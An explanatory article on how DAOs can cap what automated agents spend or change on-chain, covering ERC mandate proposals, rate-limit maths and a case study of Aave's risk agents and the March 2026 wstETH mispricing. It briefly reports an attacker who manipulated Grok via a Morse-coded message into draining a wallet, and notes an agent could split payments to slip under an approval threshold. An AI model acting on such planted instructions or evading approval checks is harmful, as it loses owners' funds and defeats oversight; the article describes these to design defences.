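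Limiting an agent to the money in its own wallet is easier for members to understand than a long list of permissions, since the amount the DAO sends to the wallet is the most it can lose. This suits an agent that pays contractors from a monthly budget. It doesn't help much with an agent that manages the whole treasury, because the DAO would have to put the whole treasury in the wallet.

### Checks in the token or target contract

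A token's contract processes every transfer of that token, whichever account or key starts it. *ERC: Asset-Enforced Spend Mandate* (2026), a proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, would use this to limit agents. A separate contract, the gate, would store each agent's mandate, which would set an expiry date, a permitted token and a maximum amount per transfer.

When an account tried to send tokens, the token's contract would first call the gate's `isGated` function to check whether the gate has a record for that account. If not, the transfer would go ahead. If so, the token's contract would call `checkTransfer` with the sender, the token and the amount. The gate would check, in order, for a missing, revoked or expired mandate, the wrong token and an excessive amount, and return a code for the first problem it found. On any result other than `OK`, the transfer would fail and the agent would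 receive the code. An agent over its cap could then try a smaller payment, and an agent with an expired mandate could ask for a new one.

If a thief stole the agent's key, the limits would still apply, because the tokens couldn't move without the check. But the basic proposal only caps the size of each transfer and leaves daily or monthly totals to an extension. With a balance of 100,000 tokens and a cap of 1,000 per transfer, the thief could take everything in 100 transfers unless somebody revoked the mandate first. The gate also doesn't check the recipient, so the thief could send the tokens anywhere.

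A critic on the forum pointed out that every token would have to adopt the gate, so it wouldn't cover ether or the many tokens already in use. The critic preferred delegation through ERC-7710, since the token then processes an ordinary transfer and needs no changes. The proposer agreed that delegation is better for an agent spending arbitrary tokens, but replied that it can't restrict an agent that holds the tokens itself, because the agent can call the token's `transfer` function directly.

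Where the check must run depends on who controls the account holding the money. A DAO that keeps its money in its own account can use an account-level check with any token. If the money has to sit in an account the agent fully controls, only the token can enforce a limit. The DAO then also has to control the agent's mandate in the gate and trust the token's issuer not to remove the check. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026), a wider proposal on mandates for regulated assets, allows the check to run in either the token or the account. It was still a draft in December 2026, and its team and the proposer agreed to combine their work.

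A DAO can also put checks in other contracts that it runs. If it operates a lending service, for instance, the contract that sets interest rates can reject unauthorised changes from any account. Chainlink's ready-made *Role Based Access Control Policy* does this by checking whether the caller holds a role that permits the function. It doesn't examine the function's arguments, so it can control who changes an interest rate, but the DAO would need a second rule to limit the size of the change.

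### Permission limits and per-action checks

*A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) examines which published standards limit what an agent can do on-chain. It covers the 271 files numbered 7000 or higher among the 611 in Ethereum's public collection of ERCs in August 2026. A search scored the full text of each for 11 concepts, including delegation, caps, expiry and revocation. The paper also draws on a full reading of the highest-ranked proposals and on 73 posts in five discussion threads.

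Of the six standards on the resulting map, only ERC-8196, the wallet standard that requires proof of compliance with an owner's policy, is Final. The other five, ERC-7710, ERC-7715, ERC-8199, ERC-8226 and ERC-8273, are drafts. Anyone can repeat the search, though it leaves out proposals that Ethereum's editors hadn't yet merged into the collection. The author discloses working on a rival standard, ERC-8370.

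Firdani, a reader of the survey, noticed that all 11 concepts describe who granted a permission, how wide it is or when it ends. None covers checking a particular action against the rules when it is taken. Firdani had an interest in the point as co-author of *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for such checks. The survey's author rescored the same 271 proposals using terms such as "attestation", "simulation" and "per-operation". ERC-7715, which deals with requests for permission, fell from 4th to 192nd, while ERC-8273, which authorises an action for a single transaction, rose from 5th to 1st.

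The survey is good evidence that a standard can have one of the two properties without the other, but not of how often that happens. For example, ERC-7780 scored zero on all 11 original concepts, yet it defines a function, `checkUserOpPolicy`, for testing an ERC-4337 operation against stored rules. The survey concludes that the two properties are almost independent, but its rankings don't show that, since ERC-8273 scored highly on both. The second search also produced false positives, including a proposal for logging environmental impact.

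A DAO needs both recorded limits and a check that enforces them. A recorded limit, like those in the policy registries described earlier, stops nothing unless the agent's account or the token reads it. A check without useful limits also fails, as when an account inspects every call and allows all of them. The Roles Modifier stores the limits and tests each call against them, so a DAO that uses it doesn't have to connect two separate systems.

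The survey also found no standard that automatically applies an agent's limits to other agents it creates. In the version of ERC-8226 that the survey examined, a new agent starts with no authority, and only the owner can grant it any. That is safe, but each new agent needs a separate grant. kpk's Sub-roles Modifier lets a manager authorise new agents without exceeding the voted limits. Anyone who wants this elsewhere has to build it without a common standard.

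## Which rules can a contract enforce, and which can it not?

A contract can enforce any rule that it can check in every case by comparing the agent's call with values on the blockchain. For example, it can enforce "pay no more than 5,000 tokens" but not "act prudently". The enforceable rules come in a few standard forms.

| Rule | What the contract checks | What the rule alone still allows |
|---|---|---|
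| Allowed target | The address of the contract the agent calls | Any function on that contract |
| Allowed function | The first four bytes of the call | Any arguments |
| Argument bound | One value in the call, such as the recipient | Anything in the other arguments |
| Expiry | The time of the block | Any number of calls before the date |
| Per-transaction cap | The amount of one payment | Many payments just under the cap |
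| Lifetime cap | The total so far | Spending the whole total at once |
| Rate limit | An allowance that refills over time | A steady drain at the permitted speed |

### A mandate under ERC-8226

The draft standard ERC-8226, written by Rossi and colleagues for regulated assets such as tokenised fund units, combines all seven rules in one mandate. Each mandate names a principal, whose assets are at stake, an agent, and a target, which is the contract the agent may call. A registry holds at most one active mandate for each combination of the three. If there were two, their limits would add up, and the principal could revoke one and leave the other in force.

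The mandate lists the actions the agent may take on the target, each with its own constraints. A constraint compares the 32-byte value at a given position in the call with a stored value. It can require the call's value to be equal to the stored value, different from it, at most that value, or at least that value. Several "equals" constraints on the same position work as a list of permitted values. An agent that pays contractors might have one action, `transfer`, with five permitted recipients and an amount of at most 8,000.

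Each limit applies to the movement of one asset in one direction, either out of the principal's account or into it. Inflows need limits because receiving an asset can create an obligation, as when an agent borrows. Every limit has a per-transaction cap, a lifetime cap and a rate limit, any of which the principal can switch off.

A DAO can be the principal. Its payload can call `grantMandate` directly, or someone can submit a signed grant that the DAO's account confirms through ERC-1271, Ethereum's standard for contract signatures. Either way, a compliance provider must first confirm the DAO's verified identity, which may be difficult if the DAO has no legal entity. The DAO can also appoint an operator, such as its treasury manager. But an operator can grant and revoke mandates on the DAO's behalf, so it could replace the voted limits with looser ones.

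Only the principal or its operator can revoke a mandate. An enforcer, a type of guardian (somebody who can halt an agent without a vote), can freeze the agent and later lift the freeze. Rossi and colleagues split the powers this way because revocation is permanent. An enforcer who could revoke mandates could end arrangements that members wanted to keep, and the DAO would have to vote again to restore them. A freeze stops the agent's mandates from every principal in the registry, so two DAOs that share an agent would both lose its services.

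### How a rate limit refills

The allowance refills continuously. At any moment it is

$$\min\left(\text{capacity},\ \text{available} + \text{elapsed} \times \frac{\text{refillAmount}}{\text{refillPeriod}}\right)$$

where "available" is the allowance left after the last payment and "elapsed" is the time since then. If the capacity is 10,000 tokens, the refill is 10,000 per day and the allowance starts full, three attempted payments might go as follows.

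| Time | Allowance before | Payment | Result | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 10,000 | 8,000 | Succeeds | 2,000 |
| 15:00 | 2,000 + 2,500 = 4,500 | 5,000 | Fails | 4,500 |
| 21:00 | 2,000 + 5,000 = 7,000 | 5,000 | Succeeds | 2,000 |

The second payment would have succeeded 72 minutes later.

In these 12 hours the agent moved 13,000 tokens, more than the capacity. The most it can move in a period of length $T$ is

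$$\text{capacity} + \text{refillAmount} \times \frac{T}{\text{refillPeriod}}$$

which here comes to 20,000 in a day. Members who want no more than 10,000 to leave in any 24 hours could set a capacity of 4,000 and a refill of 6,000 per day. An allowance that reset at midnight would be worse, since the agent could spend 10,000 just before midnight and 10,000 just after.

Spark, which moves money for the DAO Sky (formerly MakerDAO) into lending markets, uses essentially the same formula. The agent is an account called the relayer. An off-chain controller runs it, and that controller is apparently a conventional program, not a language model. If governance hasn't set a limit for an asset, the limit counts as zero and the call fails, so Spark's limits also serve as a list of permitted assets.

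In April 2025, MakerDAO (2025) held a vote on changing one of these limits. The proposal would raise the capacity for deposits into SparkLend, Spark's lending service, from 20 million to 100 million USDC, and the daily refill from 10 million to 50 million. By the formula, the most the relayer could deposit in 24 hours would rise from 30 million to 150 million. A member who mistook the new capacity for a daily ceiling would have underestimated that maximum by 50 million.

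### Rules that need judgement

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the disclosure was on time by comparing two dates. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a program given that job would pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict. Lawyers similarly distinguish rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards such as prudence, whose content is set only when somebody judges the conduct.

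Rhodes broke down the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, into 231 conditions. A language model labelled 78 of these as needing judgement, so that count is approximate. Rhodes also asked four language models to sort the conditions in a set of rules for AI agents. All four tended to label conditions that needed judgement as ones a program could check, and they mislabelled between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. A DAO that asked a model to turn its investment policy into contract code might therefore get fixed checks where it needed a person to decide.

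When a contract can't check the rule members want, they can often write a narrower one that it can check. Instead of "avoid conflicts of interest", they could forbid the agent from paying any address on a list of its operator's accounts. A contract can check that exactly, but it would miss payments to an unlisted account, or a purchase of a token that the operator privately holds.

Translating written rules into code can also introduce more ordinary errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into fixed checks on an agent's tool calls. They had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer because of structural faults. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the two lookup tools used to authenticate users. The finished checks still reduced the share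 of the agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

If a DAO required a verified payee before any transaction, the rule might block the transaction that records the verification, and members would need another vote to fix it. Even a rule that works may not match what members meant. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the right test is whether a rule's text and code agree in every situation, but nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous.

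A language model could also make the judgement, but only as an extra condition. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, can use a model to answer a narrow yes/no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If an attacker tricks the model into answering "yes", the email can still go only to the recipient that the fixed rules permit. A DAO could require a "yes" from a model before each payment. The model would run off-chain, so members would have to trust whoever reported its answer. A wrong "no" would hold up a legitimate payment, but a wrong "yes" couldn't raise the voted caps.

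In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a wallet's proposed transactions and stopped 58.3% of the harmful ones. It objected to every large exchange in which an attacker could exploit the lack of a minimum price. But it approved every deposit into a fake bridge (a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains), because the calls looked the same as calls to a real bridge.

### Approval and proof in place of judgement

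DAOs can also require evidence that somebody or something has checked the action. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends human approval above a threshold. But unless a rate limit stops it, an agent can get around the threshold by splitting its payments. If a committee must approve payments above 10,000 tokens, the agent can make ten payments of 9,000.

Approval proves that someone with the right key agreed to the transaction, but they may not have understood it. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* reports that on 12 March 2026, a person using Aave's website exchanged more than \$50 million of one token for about \$36,000 of another. According to ForkLog (2026), the site had displayed a warning of 99.9% price impact (how far a trade moves the price against the trader), and the user ticked a consent box on a mobile phone. No agent took part, but a committee member approving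 an agent's trade could make the same mistake.

Ethereum's ERC-8196 relies on proof that an action complied with a registered policy. The policy lists the allowed actions, the allowed and blocked contracts, a maximum value per transaction, start and end dates, and optionally a daily limit. The agent signs both the action and a hash of the policy. The wallet also keeps a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite it undetected. Members can then show which policy covered a payment and that the payment complied with it.

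DAO members would need to read the fields carefully. The value limits are in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A token transfer usually sends no ether and puts the amount in the call's data, so the cap won't limit tokens unless the wallet also reads that data. The wallet must also check the agent's risk score against `minVerificationScore`. Despite its name, this field sets a maximum, because a higher score means more risk. A vote to raise it would therefore loosen the policy, even if members meant to make it stricter.

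Attackers can read a published policy and stay just inside it, so in ERC-8354, the draft mentioned earlier, Fatonie and colleagues keep the policy secret and put only its hash on the chain. The guard contract runs an action only with a zero-knowledge proof of an off-chain program's verdict. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The guard accepts each proof only once.

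The proof shows that the hidden policy permitted the action. Fatonie and colleagues warn that it "proves execution, not judgment", since a policy that allows everything would also produce valid proofs. So would a faulty program that applied the wrong rule consistently.

Keeping a policy secret is awkward for a DAO because its members would be voting on a hash of rules they couldn't read. They could let a few auditors read the policy and check it against the hash, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors' description of it. If an agent were refused, its operator also couldn't tell whether the cause was a harsh rule or a mistake.

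None of these substitutes shows that the policy was wise. An agent could lose most of a treasury while staying within its limits, and the ERC-8196 log would record no violations.

### Why a cap on amounts doesn't cap harm

Caps stop some bad accidents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about \$450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about \$320. A cap of \$1,000 per payment would have blocked the transfer without anyone needing to know why the agent made it.

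However, an attacker must not be able to raise the cap. The same paper describes an attacker who widened the permissions of a wallet belonging to Grok, a language model, by sending the wallet a membership token. The attacker then had Grok decode a Morse-code message containing a transfer instruction, and a bot with access to the wallet sent the attacker about \$150,000 in tokens.

An amount cap also doesn't limit how little the account gets in return. An agent allowed to exchange 50,000 tokens can exchange them for almost nothing and stay within its cap. *Proof-Gated Signing* addresses this by having the wallet compare its balances before and after each transaction and cancel the whole transaction if it would lose too much. The paper's system prevented harm in 93.6% of 140 harmful scenarios, compared with 71.4% for a list of allowed contracts, functions and recipients. The system's designer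 also created the scenarios, so the rates are unlikely to carry over directly to real attacks.

Simulating each transaction before signing did worse than the list, at 57.9%, partly because an attacker could change a price or a contract between simulation and execution. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Alqithami ranks agents with mandatory simulation a level above those with only on-chain limits, but keeps the limits at the higher level too. The simulation results suggest that keeping them is right.

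All nine failures of the full system were slow drains. In each, the agent made 20 to 30 exchanges with an attacker's pool and lost about 1.8% on every exchange, which was within the 3% the policy allowed. A \$5,000 loss budget per session kept the attacker's gain below \$4,800. But the budget also counted ordinary trading fees as losses, and in a separate test it blocked 9 of 200 legitimate transactions.

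Even for simple payments, how well a rule limits misdirected funds depends on whether it caps the amount or the number of payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a backup recipient for each and allows one switch to a backup. The 12-unit payment should now go to its backup, but the contract can't verify that in time. A cap on the total sent to backups must be at least 12 to allow this switch. A compromised agent can then send 12 units to the outdated recipient and the other three payments, also 12 units in total, to their backups, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the rule instead allows only one payment to a backup, the agent can misdirect at most 16 units.

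No rule could get below 16 without blocking a plan the payer had approved, because the contract can't identify which approved plan is current. Counting payments had a smaller advantage on more realistic data, where it cut the worst loss by 2.7% to 16.9%.

Some losses don't count toward a spending limit. An account enforcing an ERC-8226 mandate measures only the change in its own balance. If the DAO has a million tokens deposited in a lending pool, an agent allowed to withdraw them could send them straight to another address without using any of its allowance. The mandate therefore also needs a constraint that specifies the recipient.

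An agent that changes parameters can cost other people a lot of money without moving any itself. For example, a misconfigured oracle at Aave led to about \$27 million of liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral) in March 2026, according to Dune.

### The most extreme permitted action

Before voting on an agent's permissions, members can ask what would happen if it took the most extreme permitted action as often as permitted. They don't have to predict whether it would. For example, an agent might be allowed to exchange USDC for ether, with a capacity of 50,000 USDC, a refill of 50,000 a day and no rule on price. It could give away 100,000 USDC in 24 hours.

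A price floor like Spark's, set to require at least \$0.995 back for each \$1 the agent exchanges, reduces the worst loss in the same period to \$500 if the prices are accurate and the check works. ChainSecurity's *GroveLabs GroveALMController 2 Audit*, which covers software derived from Spark's, found that the corresponding check was ineffective for operations on the exchange Uniswap v3.

The same question is useful for judging a fix. After the \$50 million exchange, Aave's website began blocking trades with a price impact above 25% by default. A \$50 million trade just under that limit could still lose about \$12.5 million.

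Spark's security model assumes that an attacker may gain control of the relayer, so its designers have to consider the worst the relayer could do, which depends on the numbers that members choose. In a separate audit of a Spark component that anyone can call, ChainSecurity concluded that rate limits were the only technical bound on transfers through one route, so that route's safety depended on governance setting the limits conservatively.

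*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the test a formal version, the "maximal blast radius" of an agent $p$:

$$BR_{\max}(p) = R(S(p)) \cap \{r : \text{blast}(r) \leq \beta_{\max}(p) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p)\}$$

Here $R(S(p))$ is everything the agent's permissions reach, $\text{blast}(r)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the damage possible through resource $r$, and the right-hand side of the inequality is the agent's remaining damage budget. If an agent delegates to another, the second agent's radius can't be larger than the first's. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the scores.

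For payments, the amount is a reasonable score. For parameters, members would have to estimate the effect on everyone who uses the service. Suppose an agent at a lending service may lower the value it assigns to some collateral by up to 3%. If \$40 million of loans are within 3% of liquidation and each liquidation costs the borrower 5%, one permitted change could cost borrowers \$2 million. A month later, \$80 million of loans might be within 3% of liquidation, and the same change could cost \$4 million without anyone having voted to change the rule.

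## What happened when a DAO put automated agents under voted limits?

On 10 March 2026, an automated agent at Aave set the price of one kind of collateral about 2.85% too low without breaking any on-chain limit. This triggered $27 million of liquidations. Within two minutes, 34 accounts had lost collateral. Most of it went towards paying off their debts, which left a net loss of about $1 million.

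### Risk stewards

On Aave, people deposit tokens to earn interest, and others borrow those tokens against collateral. Holders of the AAVE token vote on how the service runs. Each borrower has a health factor:

$$\text{health factor} = \frac{\text{collateral value} \times \text{liquidation threshold}}{\text{debt}}$$

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that counts as backing for the debt. Once the health factor falls below 1, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus.

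Every market also has caps on deposits and borrowing, and settings for its interest rate. Aave eventually had more than 250 markets on 19 blockchains, too many for members to vote on each change. Aave DAO therefore created a risk steward, a contract that holds a role called RISK_ADMIN and can change these settings. Chaos Labs, which analysed risk, and BGD Labs, which wrote much of Aave's code, controlled the contract through a wallet that needed both their signatures. The contract's code limited how far and how often they could change a setting.

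The Aave DAO then tried the same arrangement without people, starting with a pilot for interest rates on a single market. Chaos Labs' software wrote its recommendations to a risk oracle, a contract that holds suggested settings, and a second steward contract applied them. Later, in Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation*, members approved a program that runs simulations when a market nears its cap and then decides whether to move the cap. (ARFC is Aave's label for a proposal at its final comment stage.) Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) reports 140 cap changes on three blockchains within a few months. The software and Aave's later agents were conventional algorithms, not language models.

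### The Risk Agents framework

Almost every new steward needed its own copy of the whole system, and members had trouble tracking which ones were active. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* proposed a shared framework in which an update goes through four steps.

1. Chaos Labs' off-chain program calculates a new value and writes it to the risk oracle.
2. An automation service calls the Agent Hub, a single contract on each blockchain that keeps a list of agents and checks general rules, such as the minimum wait between updates.
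3. The agent contract for that type of setting runs its own checks. It can use a shared range module, which compares the new value with the current one and rejects a change that is too large.
4. If the update passes, the agent contract uses its RISK_ADMIN role to change the setting.

Aave's documents call the contract in the third step the "agent", but the decisions come from the off-chain program, which the DAO didn't own.

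The Aave DAO vote ran off-chain from 22 to 25 November 2025. Holders of about 687,360 AAVE voted for the framework, nobody voted against it, and 87.71 AAVE abstained. An on-chain proposal, *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents*, then moved the existing automated updates across. Its payload registered the agents, set their ranges, gave RISK_ADMIN to each agent contract and took the role away from the old contracts. That last step closed the kind of second route that had stayed open at ENS. The main limits were these:

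| Setting | Largest change | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit and borrowing caps on seven networks | 30% of the current value | 3 days |
| Collateral settings for Pendle tokens, which pay out on a fixed date | 0.5 percentage points | 3 days |
| Discount rate used to price Pendle tokens | 1 percentage point | 2 days |
| Slope2, part of the interest rate, on two markets | 4 percentage points | 8 hours |

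These limits apply to each change, not to the total change over time. An agent that raised a cap by 30% every three days could make it almost 14 times as large in a month ($1.3^{10} \approx 13.8$).

The account that carries out the DAO's votes owned the Agent Hub, was the administrator of every agent and controlled the ranges. Members could therefore vote to tighten an agent's limits without Chaos Labs' consent. The later *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* would do this for one agent, cutting the largest change that agent could make to slope2 for wrapped ether on the Linea network from 4 percentage points to 1.5.

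LlamaRisk, a second risk firm that the DAO paid, supported the framework after asking Chaos Labs who would control the hub, what would trigger updates and whether others could reuse the code. At that stage, it published no analysis of what the agents could do at the edge of their limits.

### The update of 10 March 2026

The agent that failed managed a price cap for wstETH, a token that represents staked ether (ether that its holders have locked up to help run Ethereum, in return for rewards). As the rewards build up, each wstETH is worth slightly more stETH, a related token. An attacker who could fake a jump in this exchange rate could borrow against value that didn't exist, so Aave uses a mechanism called CAPO (Correlated Asset Price Oracle) to cap it. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) gives the formula:

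$$\text{cap} = \text{snapshot ratio} + \text{growth per second} \times (\text{time now} - \text{snapshot time})$$

The snapshot ratio is a past exchange rate, and the snapshot time is supposed to be the moment when that rate applied. If the market rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap.

Nobody had updated the ratio, about 1.1572, for more than a year. The snapshot time was old too, so the formula allowed for a long period of growth and the cap stayed above the market rate. Members had approved automatic updates off-chain in Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*. The payload that enabled them executed on the morning of 10 March, and the agent made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC.

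According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), its program wanted to replace the snapshot with the exchange rate from seven days earlier, 1.2282. This was 6.1% above the stored ratio, but the chain allowed a rise of only 3% every three days. The ratio therefore went up to

$$1.1572 \times 1.03 = 1.1919$$

The snapshot time had no matching limit and moved all the way to 3 March. The market rate on 10 March was about 1.229, since wstETH gains roughly 0.06–0.08% a week.

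| | Intended update | Actual update |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ratio | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Snapshot date | 3 March | 3 March |
| Growth allowed since then | about 0.002 | about 0.002 |
| Cap | about 1.230 | 1.1939 |
| Rate Aave used | 1.229 (market) | 1.1939 (cap) |

The error in the price was

$$1 - \frac{1.1939}{1.229} \approx 2.86\%$$

which agrees with the reported 2.855% allowing for rounding. In effect, the update cancelled more than a year of permitted growth and put back only 3%.

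The contract caused the harm by applying only half of the update. If it had rejected the whole update, the old cap would have remained and nobody would have lost anything. Setting the snapshot time 19 weeks in the past would also have worked. The ratio was 0.0371 below the market rate and the formula allowed growth of about 0.002 a week, so the earlier date would have kept the cap just above the market.

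### What borrowers lost

Many wstETH holders borrow ether against their wstETH, buy more wstETH and repeat. They need very little spare collateral because the two assets normally move together and Aave has a setting, E-Mode, that allows larger loans between such pairs. A borrower with $1,000,000 of wstETH, a liquidation threshold of 95% and a debt of $930,000 would have a health factor of 1.02. If wstETH were priced 2.85% lower, the health factor would be 0.99, and anyone could liquidate the position.

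Between 11:46 and 11:48 UTC, liquidators carried out 47 liquidations on Aave's Core and Prime markets. They repaid about $26.6 million of debt and took about $27.6 million of wstETH. All the borrowers they liquidated had health factors above 1 in the block before the update.

LlamaRisk calculated that borrowers lost $1,027,795. Of this, $760,806 was extra collateral that liquidators received because the price was too low, and the other $266,989 was bonuses on liquidations that should never have happened. The total was about 3.9% of the debt repaid. Chaos Labs counted a loss of roughly 499 ETH, which is also about $1.03 million at that day's price of $2,063. Aave was left with no bad debt (loans whose collateral no longer covers them).

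People stopped the agent and corrected the price without a vote. Chaos Labs paused the agent's updates at 13:13 UTC. It and BGD Labs then used the manual risk steward to restore the price at 15:54, a little over four hours after the update and hours after the liquidations had ended. The remaining correction to the ratio, from 1.1919 to 1.2282, was 3.05%, just over the agent's limit but within the manual stewards' limit of 5%. The stewards also cut the cap on wstETH borrowing to 1 token to prevent new loans.

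Part of the money came back through Chainlink, whose automation service had sent the update. Trading bots could see the update before it entered a block, and one of them paid to have its own transaction placed directly after it. The block builder passed about 141 ETH of that payment to the account that had sent the update, and Chainlink agreed to return the ETH to the DAO.

The plan was to reimburse the liquidated borrowers with this money, about 13 ETH of liquidation fees and up to 345 ETH from the DAO's treasury. The DAO's share was worth about $710,000 that day. A forum member asked whether Chaos Labs would pay part of it. The firm accepted responsibility but still assigned the remaining cost to the treasury, so AAVE holders would bear most of the loss from a program they couldn't inspect.

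### Two explanations of the failure

Chaos Labs' post-mortem attributed the incident to a mismatch between on-chain rules and denied any flaw in the design of CAPO or of its own program. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply on the same forum, argued that the program was at fault because the contract's 3% limit was fixed and publicly known, and the program should have produced updates that worked within it. Running the update on a copy of Ethereum, or just comparing the new cap with the market rate, would have exposed the error beforehand.

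Chaos Labs then said the cause was a gap between the on-chain and off-chain parts, which could arise only because the ratio was so out of date. It defended the 3% limit, saying it had to suit every asset that CAPO covers, including some that grow faster than wstETH. In normal use, a weekly update to wstETH would stay far below the limit.

LlamaRisk has the better argument about the program. Anyone could see before the first update that the ratio was more than a year old, and one of Chaos Labs' own remedies was to add the missing comparison between the new cap and the market rate. But LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome. It was asking for the power to co-sign manual updates, and it later took over Chaos Labs' work.

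But the on-chain rules were faulty too, because they limited one input to the price without checking the resulting price. To bind the agent, Chaos Labs' new comparison would have to run in the agent contract, not just in the firm's own software.

Chaos Labs objected to a related idea, a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations when the capped rate fell unusually far. It argued that CAPO must be able to hold the price below the market rate because an attacker may have manipulated the market rate. This is a good reason not to override the cap whenever it takes effect, but a weaker one against a check made only when an agent changes the cap. If an attacker had inflated the market rate at that moment, the update would fail and the old cap would still protect Aave.

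LlamaRisk also proposed that, before approving an agent, the DAO should publish an independent review of the most extreme update the agent's limits permit. To catch this problem, the review would have had to consider the ratio and the snapshot time together, because checking each setting's limit separately would have missed it.

### An agent that departed from its specification

LlamaRisk had reported a different kind of failure two weeks earlier. Aave's interest rates rise gently as people borrow more of a token, then steeply once borrowing passes a target. Slope2 sets how steep that second rise is. A high rate encourages borrowers to repay, so that depositors can withdraw their money.

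When borrowing of wrapped ether spiked in February 2026, the slope2 agent was supposed to raise slope2. LlamaRisk found that the agent lowered it instead, and kept it below the minimum in the agent's own published specification for more than 125 hours. The on-chain check didn't prevent this because it limited the size of each change but not its direction. The published minimum wasn't binding because the contract didn't enforce it.

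The DAO's members had read the specification, but nobody outside Chaos Labs could read the program. LlamaRisk could see each update once it reached the chain but had no access to the code, its internal settings or its tests. It couldn't establish whether the February behaviour was a bug or an undisclosed change of method. It asked to review the test suites in private. This would have let Chaos Labs keep its code secret, but members would have had to trust LlamaRisk's report.

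### A proposal for a delay and a veto

*[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* proposed a way to catch bad updates that didn't require access to the program. It covered only changes that people made through the manual steward. Chaos Labs, as "Risk Pilot", would send a recommendation to a risk oracle, and an agent contract would check it against the limits. The change would then wait one day in a separate contract, the only one in the new system with the RISK_ADMIN role. During that day LlamaRisk, as "Risk Guardian", or an existing emergency committee could cancel the change. Otherwise it would execute automatically.

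The proposal shortened the existing delay between changes from three days to two, so the total wait with the one-day timelock stayed about the same. It also let the committee cut a market's caps to the minimum immediately in an emergency.

A one-day delay would probably have prevented the March losses if it had also covered automated agents, because anyone, including LlamaRisk, could have compared the proposed cap with the market rate without needing the code. But a day would have been too slow for the slope2 agent, which could act every eight hours because a shortage of money to withdraw can develop quickly. The proposal left automated agents for a later stage, with different delays for different settings. It also gave the main role to Chaos Labs, which left soon afterwards. In April the manual steward was still a wallet with two signers.

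### Chaos Labs leaves

In early April 2026, Chaos Labs announced that it would stop working for Aave. Its main stated reasons were that other long-standing contributors had left, the new version of Aave would add work and legal risk, and the contract was losing money. Its budget had been $3 million in 2025. Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave, supported raising it to $5 million, but Chaos Labs thought the work needed at least $8 million. Stani Kulechov of Aave Labs replied that Chaos Labs had also asked to be the only risk provider and to have its vaults used exclusively in certain deals, which Aave Labs wouldn't accept.

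In its exit plan, Chaos Labs said it would immediately switch off the risk oracles for caps, interest rates and existing Pendle tokens. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) confirmed that the oracles had published nothing since 8 April. The DAO still owned the hub and the agent contracts, but these had no new recommendations to apply. Members could vote to limit or remove the agents, but they couldn't vote to keep them running, because Chaos Labs owned the program.

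Manual updates replaced automated ones. Aave Labs and LlamaRisk took over from Chaos Labs and BGD Labs as signers on the stewards' wallets on 17 networks, and both must approve each change. A forum member asked what would happen if the two disagreed, and whether their interests might conflict. LlamaRisk answered that the arrangement was the same as before, with LlamaRisk recommending changes and Aave Labs reviewing them. Others were unhappy that the company building Aave would now help set its risk limits.

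LlamaRisk also said it would prepare a vote to withdraw the on-chain access of Chaos Labs' oracles as a precaution. The June and August editions of its *Monthly Community Update* (2026) list no such vote, and it is unclear whether members ever held one. If the access is still in place, someone who gained control of the old oracles might be able to send updates within the old limits.

### What replaced the agents

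In May 2026 members renewed LlamaRisk's contract for a year and assigned it to build new automated systems that the DAO would own. The off-chain vote drew 343,220 AAVE in favour and 0.11 against, about half the support that the Risk Agents framework had received in November. LlamaRisk was to receive 3 million GHO (Aave's dollar-linked token) and 5,000 AAVE.

Its first design covers Pendle tokens. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* keeps the agent contracts, the Agent Hub and the range checks, and changes only the sender. The calculations run on the Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE), a service that runs off-chain programs and signs their results. A new contract called the router accepts a result only if it comes from a registered version of the program. It then publishes the value and calls the Agent Hub to check and apply it, all in one transaction.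 The method's adjustable parameters are stored in a public on-chain registry.

These programs are also fixed algorithms. One of them compares Aave's price for a Pendle token with the price on Pendle's exchange and adjusts Aave's price when the gap is large enough. A single update can lower the price by at most a set amount but can raise it all the way to the target, because only a fall can trigger liquidations. The limit on decreases applies to the resulting price, unlike the limit on the wstETH ratio. But it is part of the off-chain calculation, and the existing on-chain range check still applies to the change in the discount rate.

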